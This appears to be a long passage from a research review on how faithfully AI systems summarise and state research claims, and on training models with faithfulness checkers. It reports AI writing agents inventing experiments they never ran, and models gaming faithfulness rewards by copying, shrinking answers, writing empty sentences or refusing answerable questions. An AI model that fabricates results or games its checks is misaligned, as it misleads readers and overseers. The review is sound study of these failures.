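The newest models in that study are from early 2025. The closest evidence on recent models is not a replication but a study of research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, looked for conclusions that had some support in the cited documents but were stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justified. Their method, SmoothScore, uses language models for each step:

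1. Extract the report's main conclusions.
2. Collect passages from the cited documents that support each conclusion, and search separately for passages that limit or contradict it.
3. Group the passages by topic, so that evidence about speed, for example, is next to other evidence about speed.
4. Score each conclusion from 1, for a good match with the evidence, to 5, for a fundamentally misleading claim.

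The separate search for limits can find caveats that a best-match rule would ignore.

Singha Roy and colleagues consider a score of 3 or more materially misleading and a score of 4 or more severe. These are the results on the largest of their four sets of questions:

| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
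| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

One conclusion that scored 4 claimed that a whole family of image models needed fewer parameters and was less prone to overfitting. According to the cited documents, some of these models did well in particular comparisons, but they often had as many parameters as competing models and could overfit more when data were scarce.

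The exact percentages are uncertain. Two people who scored the same 73 conclusions gave identical scores to 58% and were within one point on 96%. The automatic judge agreed with one of them about as well, but that person confirmed only 62% of the conclusions that the judge had scored 3 or more.

The Claude models did worse than the GPT-5.6 models here, although earlier Claude models were among the most careful at summarising abstracts. The tasks and measures differ too much to show that Claude has become less careful, but careful summaries of single abstracts evidently don't guarantee careful conclusions from many documents.

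Part of the problem was that the agents opened few of the documents they cited (19% for Luna and 2% for Sonnet 5). The researchers therefore gave each model the full documents, instructions to match its claims to the evidence, or both. The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
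| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| Both | 12% | 25% |

The combination removed more than half of the misleading conclusions. A conclusion's main message often stayed the same, but the model added conditions and dropped words that made the conclusion sound final. This is more encouraging than the 2025 result for the prompt about inaccuracies. Asking a model to match a claim's strength and scope to the evidence may work better than asking it to avoid errors, at least when the model is given the evidence.

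### Exaggeration in press releases

Human writers also exaggerate research, and an earlier line of work tried to detect it in press releases. Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, used data from two studies in which experts had compared press releases with the papers they announced. The method compares how strongly each text claims that one thing causes another, on a scale with four levels. Applied to the diary study of office workers, the levels would look like this:

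| Level | Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No relationship | Lunchtime walks made no difference to sleep |
| 1 | Correlation | Office workers who walked at lunch reported more sleep |
| 2 | Conditional cause | Lunchtime walks might lengthen sleep |
| 3 | Cause | Lunchtime walks lengthen sleep |

A press release exaggerates a paper's main finding if it states the finding at a higher level than the paper does, and downplays it if the level is lower. Of the dataset's 663 pairs of press releases and papers, 406 had the same level. The press release exaggerated the finding in 144 pairs and downplayed it in 113.

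Wright and Augenstein tried two approaches. In one, a language model received both sentences and predicted directly whether the press release exaggerated. In the other, it predicted the level of each sentence separately, and a program compared the two. Because they had few labelled examples, they turned both tasks into fill-in-the-blank tasks. The model might receive what scientists claim and what reporters claim, then fill in the missing word in a sentence about the reporters' claims. A word such as "mistaken" counted towards exaggeration and "preliminary" towards downplaying. Training the model on both tasks together helped.

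The best macro-averaged F1 was 47.4 for the direct approach and 61.1 for comparing levels. A program that always answered "same" would score about 25. Comparing levels does better partly because a program can mistake level 3 for level 2 and still be right that the press release exaggerates a correlation. Part of the advantage also comes from the labels, which the researchers derived from the same scale.

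The models were best at recognising correlations and had the most trouble with causal claims, especially when one text said that something causes an effect and the other that it might, which is the kind of small difference an editor would most want help with. These models were small by today's standards, and current ones would very likely do better. *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (2022) reused the classifier that predicts levels to look for exaggeration between findings in papers and in the news.

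Even a perfect classifier of this kind would miss overgeneralisation. "People who walk at lunch report more sleep" and the finding of the diary study are both correlations, so both get a 1 and the verdict is "same". The scale would catch the causal claim in the diabetes summary, but not the extension of a finding from 120 office workers to everyone.

*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used a broader measure that includes unjustified generalisation. It paired each of 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers with evidence from the rest of the claim's paper. Eight language models scored each claim from 0 to 1 for how far its wording went beyond the evidence, sometimes with the paper's peer reviews as context. The average of these scores became the reference. Two experts who rated 30 of the claims agreed reasonably well with the automatic scores.

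After training on such scores, the best small model had a correlation of 0.65 with the reference and an average error of 0.15. It then scored four differently worded claims about the same evidence on how a model's internal representations of sentences moved during training. It gave 0.85 to a claim to "formally prove" the effect, 0.6 to one that called the movement "consistent", 0.2 to a plainer version and 0.1 to the most cautious.

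The model put the versions in the right order, but the gap between the two mildest is smaller than its average error. A model that gave higher scores to stronger words, regardless of the source, would also have produced this order. A harder test would include a paper that contains a formal proof, where "formally prove" should get a low score.

### "Linear classifiers"

In one small audit of papers written by AI systems, five of the seven errors that people found were claims that were slightly too broad. In *Scientist Crew*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) built a team of 30 AI agents that turns a research project's files into a paper. The agents recompute every number from the raw results and compare every citation with the cited abstract. They also keep a "claim ledger", a list of what the paper may claim and the evidence for each claim. A language model called the claim auditor compares each sentence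 of the paper with the ledger.

Two people audited five finished papers, two by ScientistCrew and three by a single AI agent. The most common error was overreach, which they found in four of the papers. Only one of the 618 numbers they checked was wrong, a p-value that the single agent had reported. They found one citation that only partly supported its sentence, and no faulty entries in the reference lists.

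One ScientistCrew abstract began "Label noise lowers the accuracy of linear classifiers", where label noise means wrong labels in the training data. The study had tested only one linear classifier, logistic regression. The single agent's paper on the same study made a similar error by referring to "simple classifiers". Another paper stated that a measure "does not improve", although it improved in one of the settings in the paper's own table.

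The ledger partly explains why ScientistCrew's auditor missed such sentences. The auditor matched "Wrong training labels can cost a linear classifier accuracy" to a supported claim in the ledger about logistic regression, then accepted the sentence despite its broader wording. When Nguyen and Bagci ran the same auditor on the finished paper without the ledger, it flagged the sentence.

A more general difficulty, which also affects entailment checkers, is that replacing a word with a broader one is often valid, but not when the sentence is about a whole class. If an office worker slept longer, then a person slept longer, and if logistic regression lost accuracy, then a linear classifier did. But "office workers sleep longer" doesn't imply "people sleep longer". Besides recognizing that logistic regression is a linear classifier, a checker therefore has to determine whether the sentence is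 about one case or all of them, which in English can depend on a single "a" or "s".

To address this, Nguyen and Bagci added the study's limits to the ledger. It now lists each broader phrase a writer might be tempted to use, along with what the study actually tested and why the difference matters. For example, the entry for "linear classifiers" notes that the study tested only logistic regression. A program rejects any sentence that uses a listed phrase, unless the sentence cites other work, presents the phrase as a limit or names what the study tested. If a claim contains a word such as "all" or "every", the ledger must also record the number of settings in which the claim holds.

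They compared the old and new checks on the five audited papers, which contained five overreaching sentences and 173 that the people had accepted:

| Check | Overreaching sentences caught | Accepted sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original auditor | 3 of 5 | 24 of 173 |
| Auditor with a list of limits | 4 of 5 | 21 of 173 |
| Program using the list, without a model | 2 of 5 | 12 of 173 |

The improvement from three to four is a single sentence. Nguyen and Bagci also wrote the new rules after seeing the human labels, so this was not a test on unseen errors. Even if it had been, four out of five would be compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%. The false alarm result is better supported, since with either auditor, more than four in five flags were on sentences that people had accepted.

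An earlier test in the same paper gave much better results. The researchers rewrote six claims to go beyond their evidence, and the auditor found all six in each of three runs, with only two false alarms. But one edit changed an admission that the study had made no comparison with other methods into a claim to outperform them. Planted overclaims like this are easier to notice than "linear classifiers", so they are a poor guide to how many natural overclaims a checker will find.

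Listing limits is still a good idea, because it gives the checker something definite to look for. The diary study's list could include "people", because the study tested only office workers, and "sleep", because it measured sleep only by diary. A program could then stop "People who walk at lunch report more sleep" without judging how well the study supports it. But it would miss other broad words that nobody had listed, such as "adults" or "staff".

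The extra agents did not reduce errors overall. On the two studies that both systems wrote up, each system averaged 1.5 errors per paper, though ScientistCrew generated about 90 times as much output text.

### Experiments that never happened

All of these checks need a trustworthy source, and an AI-written paper may not be one. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a published paper and its code, tries to improve the method and writes a new paper. The researchers who built it compared three of its papers with the code and experimental results.

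The three papers reported findings that were not evident from their own figures, though none cited a paper that did not exist. During development, the researchers had also seen the system explain good scores with plausible reasons that had no evidence behind them. The papers also described additional experiments that the system had never run, although the writing agent had instructions not to do so. Most of these were minor analyses outside the main results, where a reader would be less likely to check.

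Feedback from an automatic reviewer made this worse. When the reviewer asked for more ablation studies, which remove one part of a method to measure its contribution, the writing agent often invented some, and the paper's score went up. Telling the agent not to invent results helped, and giving it a detailed, well-organised summary of the real ones was particularly important, but it still invented some. The reviewer could not catch these because it had only the manuscript, where an invented experiment can look just like a real one.

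A study of two AI research systems by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah suggests that audits can be much more accurate when the auditor has more than the manuscript. They looked for faults such as testing on leaked data or choosing favourable results afterwards. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that audits in that study were 53.7% accurate with the manuscript alone and 81.5% accurate when the auditor also had files from the research workflow. If about half of the cases contained a fault, 53.7% would be barely better than guessing. The researchers constructed the test cases, so the figures don't tell us how often real papers have these faults. The faults also concern how the research was done more than the wording of the claims, but they can also make a result sound better than it is.

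Access to the workflow helps only if the system kept adequate records. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, audited their own research system, XCIENTIST, and three others. For each claim, they asked whether the completed experiments supported its scope, its certainty and the cause it gave for the result. Across three research tasks, the counts add up to the following:

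| System | Claims | Confirmed mismatches | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 137 | 1 | 7 |
| EvoScientist | 56 | 0 | 18 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 56 | 2 | 23 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 59 | 4 | 11 |

The audit mainly shows that XCIENTIST kept better records than the other systems. XCIENTIST looks much more accurate on the paper's headline measure, which combines the last two columns, but most of the difference is in claims that the auditors could not verify, and a missing record doesn't make a claim false. Even with the files, the auditors had to leave about a third of the other systems' claims undecided or nearly so.

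### The body of the paper or the results

An abstract is itself a summary, so a title that matches the abstract may still overclaim. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS 120B full articles from eight journals and asked it how strongly each section claimed the main result. In six of the journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion and stronger in the abstract. In the humanities and social science journals, it was about equally strong in every section. These are one model's ratings of one publisher's articles, without human ratings for comparison, but they suggest that caveats are often missing from the abstract.

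The conclusions section is not much better, since Thelwall's model sometimes rated its claims as even stronger than the abstract's. If an abstract and a conclusion both say "linear classifiers", a checker that looks for the best-matching passage will find a sentence in the conclusion that supports the abstract almost word for word. The checker should instead compare the abstract with the methods, the results and any stated limitations. For the ScientistCrew paper, a description of the models tested would be enough to show that "linear classifiers" was too broad.

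If a human-written paper's data are not available, its body is usually the best source for checking the abstract. A checker can compare the two to find out whether the abstract claims more than the body does, but not whether the body is correct.

For a paper by an AI system, the body is much weaker evidence for the abstract's claims, because the same system may have written both. If the abstract mentions an invented ablation study, a body that describes the same study would fully support it. The checker should therefore verify the body against the raw results, code and logs before comparing the abstract with it.

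The results files can't fully replace the body of the paper. They may contain accuracy figures for logistic regression but no warning that readers might apply them to all linear classifiers. A person or program still has to identify what the study didn't test, and this is easiest to write down before anyone drafts the abstract.

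## Does training on a checker's score make summaries more faithful?

Developers can use a checker to train the model that writes titles and summaries. The best evidence that this works is a 2023 experiment at Google, in which human raters judged about twice as many summaries faithful after training. However, the checker's score overstated how faithful the summaries had become, and experiments on newer models have relied mostly on such scores.

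### Filters, preference pairs and rewards

The simplest way to use a checker in training is to filter the data. Developers usually teach a summariser to imitate human-written summaries, and a checker can first remove the ones their sources don't support. The model then has fewer bad examples to imitate, but filtering doesn't correct the mistakes it makes on its own.

Preference pairs address the model's own mistakes. The model writes two summaries of one source, the checker scores both, and training makes the better-scoring one more likely relative to the other.

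In reinforcement learning, the checker's score is the reward. The model writes new summaries in every round, so training responds to the mistakes the model currently makes.

### Entailment by a reference summary

In *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, Pasunuru and Bansal (2018) rewarded a small news summariser for writing sentences entailed by a human-written reference summary, rather than by the article. A classifier estimated the probability that the reference entailed each sentence of the new summary. Very short sentences got misleadingly high scores, so the reward was the average probability multiplied by the ratio of the new summary's length to the reference's.

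They reasoned that an article entails its reference summary, so it also entails whatever follows from the reference. Using the whole article as the premise had worked less well, probably because the classifier had learned from short premises. The average entailment score rose only from 27.2% to 29.0%, and a reward for matching the reference's wording had already raised it to 28.2%.

The reasoning fails if the reference overclaims. Suppose the reference for the diary study of office workers were "Lunchtime walks help office workers sleep". The reward would then be high for a causal overclaim and low for a title stating that the cause was unclear. Scoring summaries against the source avoids this problem and lets developers train on articles that nobody has summarised.

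Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) took that approach in *Multi-Perspective Abstractive Answer Summarization*. They worked with summaries of answers from an online forum and scored them in the same way as the simpler version of SummaC. They also found that accuracy on ordinary entailment tests is a poor guide to choosing a checker. Two models scored 90.2% and 89.9% on a standard test, but when they had to tell a faithful summary sentence from an unfaithful one, the first was right 89.8% of the time and the second only 71.9%.

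### A reward with an anchor

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used the whole article as the premise. Their checker was a T5 model with 11 billion parameters. They first taught another T5 model to summarise by imitating human summaries, then trained it further with this reward:

reward = (1 − α) log *P*(entailed) + α log(π₀ / π)

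Here *P*(entailed) is the checker's probability that the article entails the summary, π₀ is the probability that the original model would write that summary, and π is the probability that the model in training would write it. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms.

The first term rewards summaries that the checker scores as supported by the source, and the second keeps the model close to the original. If the model has become ten times as likely as the original to write a particular summary, the logarithm is −2.3, which lowers the reward. Without the second term, the model could get a high reward for anything the checker accepts, such as a copied sentence or one with almost no content. The original model would rarely write such sentences, so the second term lowers the reward if the model starts writing them often.

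If training on this reward worked perfectly, the model's probability of writing a summary would be proportional to π₀ × *P*(entailed)ᵏ, where *k* = (1 − α)/α. The researchers tested α = 0.1 (*k* = 9) and α = 0.2 (*k* = 4).

Suppose the original model is equally likely to write two titles for the diary study, and the checker gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. With α = 0.1, the trained model would favour the first by (0.9/0.6)⁹, or about 38 to 1. With α = 0.2, the ratio would be about 5 to 1. If the checker gave both titles 0.9, they would stay equally likely. If it scored a causal overclaim above the supported title, training would make the model favour the overclaim.

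### Results on BBC articles

Roit and colleagues ran their main experiment on XSum, a collection of about 200,000 BBC articles. The first sentence of each article serves as the summary and the rest as the source. The first sentence often contains details that the rest doesn't repeat, so a model that imitates these summaries learns to add details.

| | Original model | Filtered data | Reward, α = 0.2 | Reward, α = 0.1 |
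|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by the checker | 63.9% | 74.5% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Supported, according to raters | 27.3% | 31.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Captures the main idea, according to raters | 61.6% | 61.3% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Concise, according to raters | 35.0% | 34.3% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| Average length in words | 21.7 | 20.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Words that also appear in the article | 68.9% | 69.2% | 72.1% | 75.0% |

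The two reward settings also differed in temperature. The setting with α = 0.1 used a temperature of 1, and the setting with α = 0.2 used 0.3. In separate tests, lowering α and raising the temperature each increased the checker's scores.

Training on the checker's score made summaries more faithful. Three people rated each summary of 100 articles and were told to answer "no" for any slight deviation. The checker played no part in their ratings. The share of summaries rated as supported rose from 27.3% to 56.6%, much more than the margin of error of about five points on each figure. The summaries became shorter and shared more words with the articles, but raters also thought more of them captured the main idea. The BBC's own first sentences did worse than any of the models, with 23.6% supported by the rest of the article.

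Much of the improvement came from leaving out details. The researchers examined 60 cases in which the checker's verdict on a summary changed during training with α = 0.2, usually from fail to pass. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail, such as "on suspicion of manslaughter" from a sentence about two arrests. In 13, it had replaced a specific phrase with a broader one, such as "landed in Florida" with "returned to Earth" in a sentence about two astronauts.

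Broader wording is safe for a single event like this, but in a summary of research, the same habit could turn "office workers" into "people". If the checker didn't detect the difference, training on its score could encourage overgeneralisation.

### Errors the checker missed

Roit and colleagues used the same classifier as the reward in training and as a measure of success. It passed 94.7% of the summaries, but raters found only 56.6% supported by their sources, so the pass rate overstates how faithful the summaries became.

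Training cut the share of summaries that the checker rejected as unfaithful from 36.1% to 5.3%, and the share that the raters rejected from 72.7% to 43.4%. These drops are similar in percentage points, 31 and 29, but the checker's rejections fell by 85% and the raters' by 40%.

The checker also became much less useful as a detector. Even if all its rejections were correct, it caught at most half of the unfaithful summaries before training and about an eighth afterwards. These shares are approximate, because the raters judged only 100 articles and the checker judged the whole test set. But a drop makes sense, since training removes the errors the checker can detect and leaves the rest.

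With α = 0.1, most raters still considered 39 summaries unsupported. In 28 of them, the problem was a local addition, usually a name, number, place or job title. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article didn't mention his job. The checker had accepted most of these summaries, perhaps because it had learned such facts in its own training. Developers should therefore have people, or at least a different checker, evaluate the finished model instead of relying on the checker used in training.

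### The same checker as a filter

Filtering the training data with the same classifier helped much less. It removed about 40% of the examples, but the share of summaries that raters considered supported rose only from 27.3% to 31.3%, which could be chance.

One reason is that the filter let many bad examples through. If the raters' figure of 23.6% is typical of XSum's human-written summaries, at least three in five of those that passed the filter were still unsupported. Reinforcement learning used the same imperfect classifier but applied it to the model's own summaries, so these could become much better than the human examples.

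Filtering had worked better for headlines in *Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation* (Matsumaru, Takase and Okazaki, 2020). The English examples paired each headline with only the first sentence of its article, and in a sample that people checked, 70.3% of those sentences entailed the headline. The researchers used an entailment classifier to remove 29% of the examples, then replaced the removed headlines with ones written by a model.

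After a classifier was used to filter the training data, one person judged 85.3% of 109 generated headlines truthful, compared with 77.1% before. For one story, the model trained on unfiltered data wrote "Suspected Militants Kill Five in Kashmir", although the source sentence didn't mention Kashmir. The new model left the place out. On Japanese headlines, the share rose only from 89.9% to 92.7%, a difference of three headlines. These samples are small, but they suggest that filtering can help when the classifier is accurate and most of the data is already good.

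### Preference pairs

In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) used two checkers to choose between summaries, SummaC and one that compared the meanings of sentences. They kept a pair of summaries only if both checkers preferred the same one, which removed 27% to 37% of the pairs. The two summaries in each pair also had similar wording, so that training would focus on factual differences. *TrueBrief* (2026), which creates preference data by adding errors to summaries, warns that a model can otherwise learn the style of the preferred text instead of its faithfulness.

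The gains were large for an old model and small for newer ones. On XSum, the average AlignScore rose from 61.9 to 86.6 for BART, but only from 86.1 to 88.7 for Llama 3.2 and from 82.5 to 83.2 for a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Training with a single checker sometimes lowered the newer models' scores. AlignScore was not part of the training, so it is a better test than the pass rate in Roit's experiment. But it is an entailment checker, like SummaC, and may miss some of the same errors.

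The trained models tended to leave out details here too. In comparisons of overall quality, ChatGPT-4o mini usually picked the summaries that the newer models wrote without this training. Ye and colleagues had also tried using the scores directly as rewards, but the models often lost their ability to summarise unless both the model and the checker were large.

Preference training can also make summaries less faithful if the preference pairs reward something other than faithfulness. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave models 940 pairs of nearly identical documents, in which one document made a claim the model would accept and the other made a claim it would reject. Before general preference training, Tulu-3 70B summarised documents with claims it would accept faithfully 4.2 percentage points more often than the others. After training, the gap was 31.2 points.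 For safety-related documents with claims the model would reject, the share of summaries that reversed the source's claim without notice rose from 6% to 47%.

The researchers suspect that the preference data penalised summaries that repeated harmful claims. Adding a faithfulness reward might counteract this, since a good checker would flag a summary that reversed a claim in its source, but they did not test that.

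### Newer models

*HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained recent Qwen models with a detector that marks unsupported passages. A summary with no marked passages gets a reward of 1. Otherwise, the reward is the negative of the fraction of its text that is marked, so a summary with a tenth of its text marked gets −0.1. The model writes several summaries of each source. The training procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each summary's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

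The researchers combined this with a reward for good writing. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Training | Summaries judged unfaithful | Creative-writing score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 17.0 |
| Faithfulness reward only | 0.7% | 9.7 |
| Writing reward only | 24.3% | 43.4 |
| Average of the two rewards | 3.7% | 28.8 |
| Writing reward only if the detector marks nothing | 1.1% | 27.5 |

Training for good writing alone more than tripled the rate of unfaithful summaries. Training for faithfulness alone made summaries shorter, more cautious, and worse written. The method in the last row avoids most of this trade-off, but it also orders the training tasks from mostly creative writing to mostly faithfulness. With the tasks in random order, the rate of unfaithful summaries was 4.1%, so withholding the writing reward doesn't by itself explain the good result.

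Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the same detector supplied the reward and judged the results. On summaries with human labels, it found only 61% of the unfaithful ones, and it would probably find a smaller share after training, as happened in Roit's experiment. The drop from 7.3% to 0.7% probably includes a real improvement, but we can't tell how large without human ratings. Some of the drop could also come from shortcuts, since *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that a faithfulness reward led a newer Qwen model to copy from its sources.

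### Headlines written for clicks

In early work on headlines, *Clickbait?* (2019) rewarded sensational wording and *Attractive or Faithful?* (2020) rewarded predicted popularity. These rewards had little to do with faithfulness. More recent commercial systems combine predicted clicks with a faithfulness reward.

*Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Baidu runs on a platform with more than 100 million daily users. A Qwen model writes several headlines for each item. Its reward includes the predicted click rate, a bonus for differing from the editor's headline, and a faithfulness term, which is 1 if another model judges the headline accurate and safe and a penalty if not. The paper calls this term a hard constraint, but the formula adds it to the others, so a headline that fails the check could still earn a good reward if its predicted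 click rate is high enough. The system raised the click rate by 2.57%, but click rate doesn't measure whether the headlines were faithful.

*Beyond Quality* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of adding a faithfulness reward to a similar system for advertisement headlines on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. The other four rewards were for clicks, diversity, format and the number of headlines. A separate entailment model gave the headlines an average score of 73.2 before reinforcement learning, 75.1 after training with those four rewards and 76.7 after training with all five. The faithfulness reward therefore added only 1.6 points, compared with 1.9 from the other four together.

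### Stance and incongruence detectors as rewards

No one appears to have used a stance or incongruence detector as the reward to train a headline generator. The closest example is an earlier system that *MuSeM* describes, in which one network writes headlines in a chosen style and others score them. One of the scoring networks learns to classify pairs of headlines and articles, which helps keep each headline matched to its article but doesn't test whether the article supports every part of the headline.

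A stance reward would give the model a positive score whenever the detector labelled the article as agreeing with the headline. With a perfect detector, the model would learn to avoid contradictions and unrelated claims. It could also learn to attribute rumours, because an article about rumours of a new iPad would be labelled as agreeing with "Rumours predict new iPad Air" but only as discussing "Apple to launch new iPad Air". However, a headline that fairly asked whether Apple would launch a new iPad Air would get no reward.

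A model trained on the scores of a perfect stance detector would not learn to get scope, cause or numbers right, because a headline that overstates them usually still gets the label "agree" and would score as high as a supported one. Training on real detectors would work less well. Those from the 2017 stance competition would mainly encourage a model to reuse the article's vocabulary.

Incongruence detectors have a different problem. They were trained to recognise text from another story, but a current model rarely writes a headline about the wrong story, so nearly all its headlines would get similar scores. The training procedure in *HARPO* would magnify the small differences between them because it divides by the standard deviation. If four headlines had congruence scores of 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99, the best one would count as much as if the scores had been 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. This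 could be worse than having no signal, because the model would learn from differences that may have nothing to do with faithfulness.

The version that scores a headline against each paragraph and uses the worst match could encourage vagueness, because a vague headline can be loosely relevant to every paragraph, while a precise one usually matches a few closely and others poorly. It would be safer to use such a detector only to apply a fixed penalty to clearly off-topic headlines, and to score the remaining differences with a checker that tests whether the source supports the headline.

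## How can a model raise the reward without becoming more faithful?

A model can raise a faithfulness reward by copying its source, writing less, declining to answer, or writing sentences too empty to be wrong. The most detailed evidence is in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, where Pham, Vu and colleagues trained four Qwen and Llama models with up to 9 billion parameters to answer questions from a few retrieved passages. The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that the checker Bespoke-MiniCheck judged the passages to support.

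### Copied sentences

The researchers classified each sentence as copied or as authored, meaning written by the model itself. A word counts as copied if it is part of a run of at least five words that also appears in the passages. A sentence counts as copied if at least half of its words do.

Copied sentences are usually supported. On ASQA, a set of factual questions that need long answers, the checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself before any training, but only 4.2% of those it copied. The gap also appears in a large collection of answers with human labels, where 12.2% of authored sentences contained errors, compared with 1.9% of copied ones.

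The effect on the reward follows from simple arithmetic. Let p be the share of an answer's sentences that are copies, s_c the share of the copied sentences that the checker accepts, and s_a the share of the authored sentences that it accepts. The reward is the weighted average of the two:

R = p × s_c + (1 − p) × s_a = s_a + p(s_c − s_a)

Suppose the checker accepts 80% of the sentences a model writes itself and 95% of those it copies. If a fifth of the sentences are copies, the reward is 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.83. If four fifths are copies, the reward rises to 0.92, although the model's own sentences are as unreliable as before.

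Choosing answers by reward favors copying even without training. When Pham and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question and picked the one with the highest reward, the copy share rose for every model and every set of questions. A publisher who generates several titles and keeps the highest-scoring one could also end up favoring copied text.

### Training on the reward

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B on the reward with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that samples several answers and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. They also tried two penalties meant to prevent shortcuts, and training on preference pairs. These are the results on ASQA:

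| Training | Reward | Copy share | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected facts included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward only | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0% | 27.6% |
| With KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| Preference pairs | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |
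| Preference pairs with equal copying | 90.4 | 44.9% | 60 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 43.8% |

With the reward alone, the score became nearly perfect while the answers got worse. They shrank from 74 words to 14, and 81% contained no sentence the model had written itself.

Like the second term in Roit and colleagues' reward, the KL penalty discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour. With the penalty, the model copied about as much as it had originally, but its refusals more than doubled and its answers became shorter and less informative.

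The copy penalty subtracted a small amount from the reward in proportion to the copy share, just enough to cancel the average advantage of a copied sentence. Copying fell sharply, but the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions. A refusal can get a high reward because the checker may treat a sentence such as "The provided passages do not contain the answer to this question" as supported. The average reward was 92.0, so the checker must have accepted most of the refusals. Across all the models and question sets, 47.2% of the refusals after this training were for questions that the passages at least partly answered, according to an LLM judge.

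Training on preference pairs also increased copying, even when the two answers in each pair had almost the same share of copied text. Choosing pairs with similar wording, as Ye and colleagues did for summaries, may therefore reduce this problem without removing it.

Llama-3.1-8B raised its reward in a different way, by writing vague sentences. After training on the reward alone, its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its reward was 99.8, but its answers included only 0.5% of the expected facts. Its copy share had fallen from 45.5% to 4.6%, so a developer who checked only for copying would have thought the training was going well.

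### Credit for each sentence

GRPO contributes to the problem because it makes each answer more or less likely as a whole. Suppose one answer has three supported sentences, one of them copied, and another has two supported sentences in the model's own words and one unsupported sentence. Their rewards are 1 and 2/3, so training makes all of the first answer more likely, including the copied sentence, and all of the second less likely, including its two supported sentences. Deleting the unsupported sentence would also raise the second answer's reward to 1, so the model can increase its reward by writing less.

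Pham and colleagues propose a method called Authored-Sentence Credit, which scores sentences separately:

1. The model writes eight answers to a question, and a program splits them into sentences.
2. Copied sentences get no credit.
3. The checker compares each remaining sentence with the question alone. If the question is enough to support the sentence, it is empty and gets no credit. "The song was released" would fail this test for a question about a song.
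4. The checker compares the sentence with the passages and returns a probability *q* that they support it. The credit is zero if *q* is 0.5 or less, and otherwise 1 − ln *q* / ln 0.5. A probability of 0.6 gives a credit of 0.26, and 0.9 gives 0.85.
5. The training procedure subtracts the average credit of all the sentences in the eight answers and divides by their standard deviation. Sentences with a positive result become more likely, and those with a negative result less likely.

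If half the sentences get a credit of 0.85 and the other half get none, their results are about +1 and −1. A copied, empty or unsupported sentence always gets the lowest result in the group, whatever else its answer contains.

The researchers tested this on five sets of questions, three of which were not used in training, and had other models judge the results. Across the 20 combinations of model and question set, the median change was a 38% fall in the error rate of authored sentences and a 46% rise in the number of supported authored sentences per answer. In every combination, the trained model copied, wrote empty sentences and refused less often than the original model.

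The average reward after this training was 90.6, lower than the 92.7 after training with only the KL penalty. But two LLM judges rated the answers about as good as the original model's, and rated the answers from the KL-only training worse.

Human readers also found an improvement, but a smaller one than the automatic judge's figures showed. For each of 250 questions, they read one authored sentence from Llama-3.1-8B before training and one from after. They found 33.2% unsupported before training and 24.8% after, a reduction of a quarter, while the automatic judge's figures for the same model and question set fell by 38%. In 75 comparisons of whole answers, people called most ties but preferred the trained model's answer 22 times and the original's 12 times, a difference small enough that it could be chance.

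The method still gives credit to any overclaim that the checker accepts, unless it is copied or empty. The copy test matches only exact strings, so a close paraphrase counts as authored. Even among authored sentences, the checker accepted 91.4% of the third most similar to the passages and 74.8% of the third least similar. Some of that difference may reflect real differences in faithfulness, but it still rewards the model for staying close to the source's wording. However, the trained models wrote fewer near-copies than the original models in 17 of the 20 combinations.

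The method also discourages correct refusals. In 181 cases, the original model declined a question that the passages didn't answer, but the trained model answered it. The judge usually preferred the refusal.

### Correct steps that add nothing

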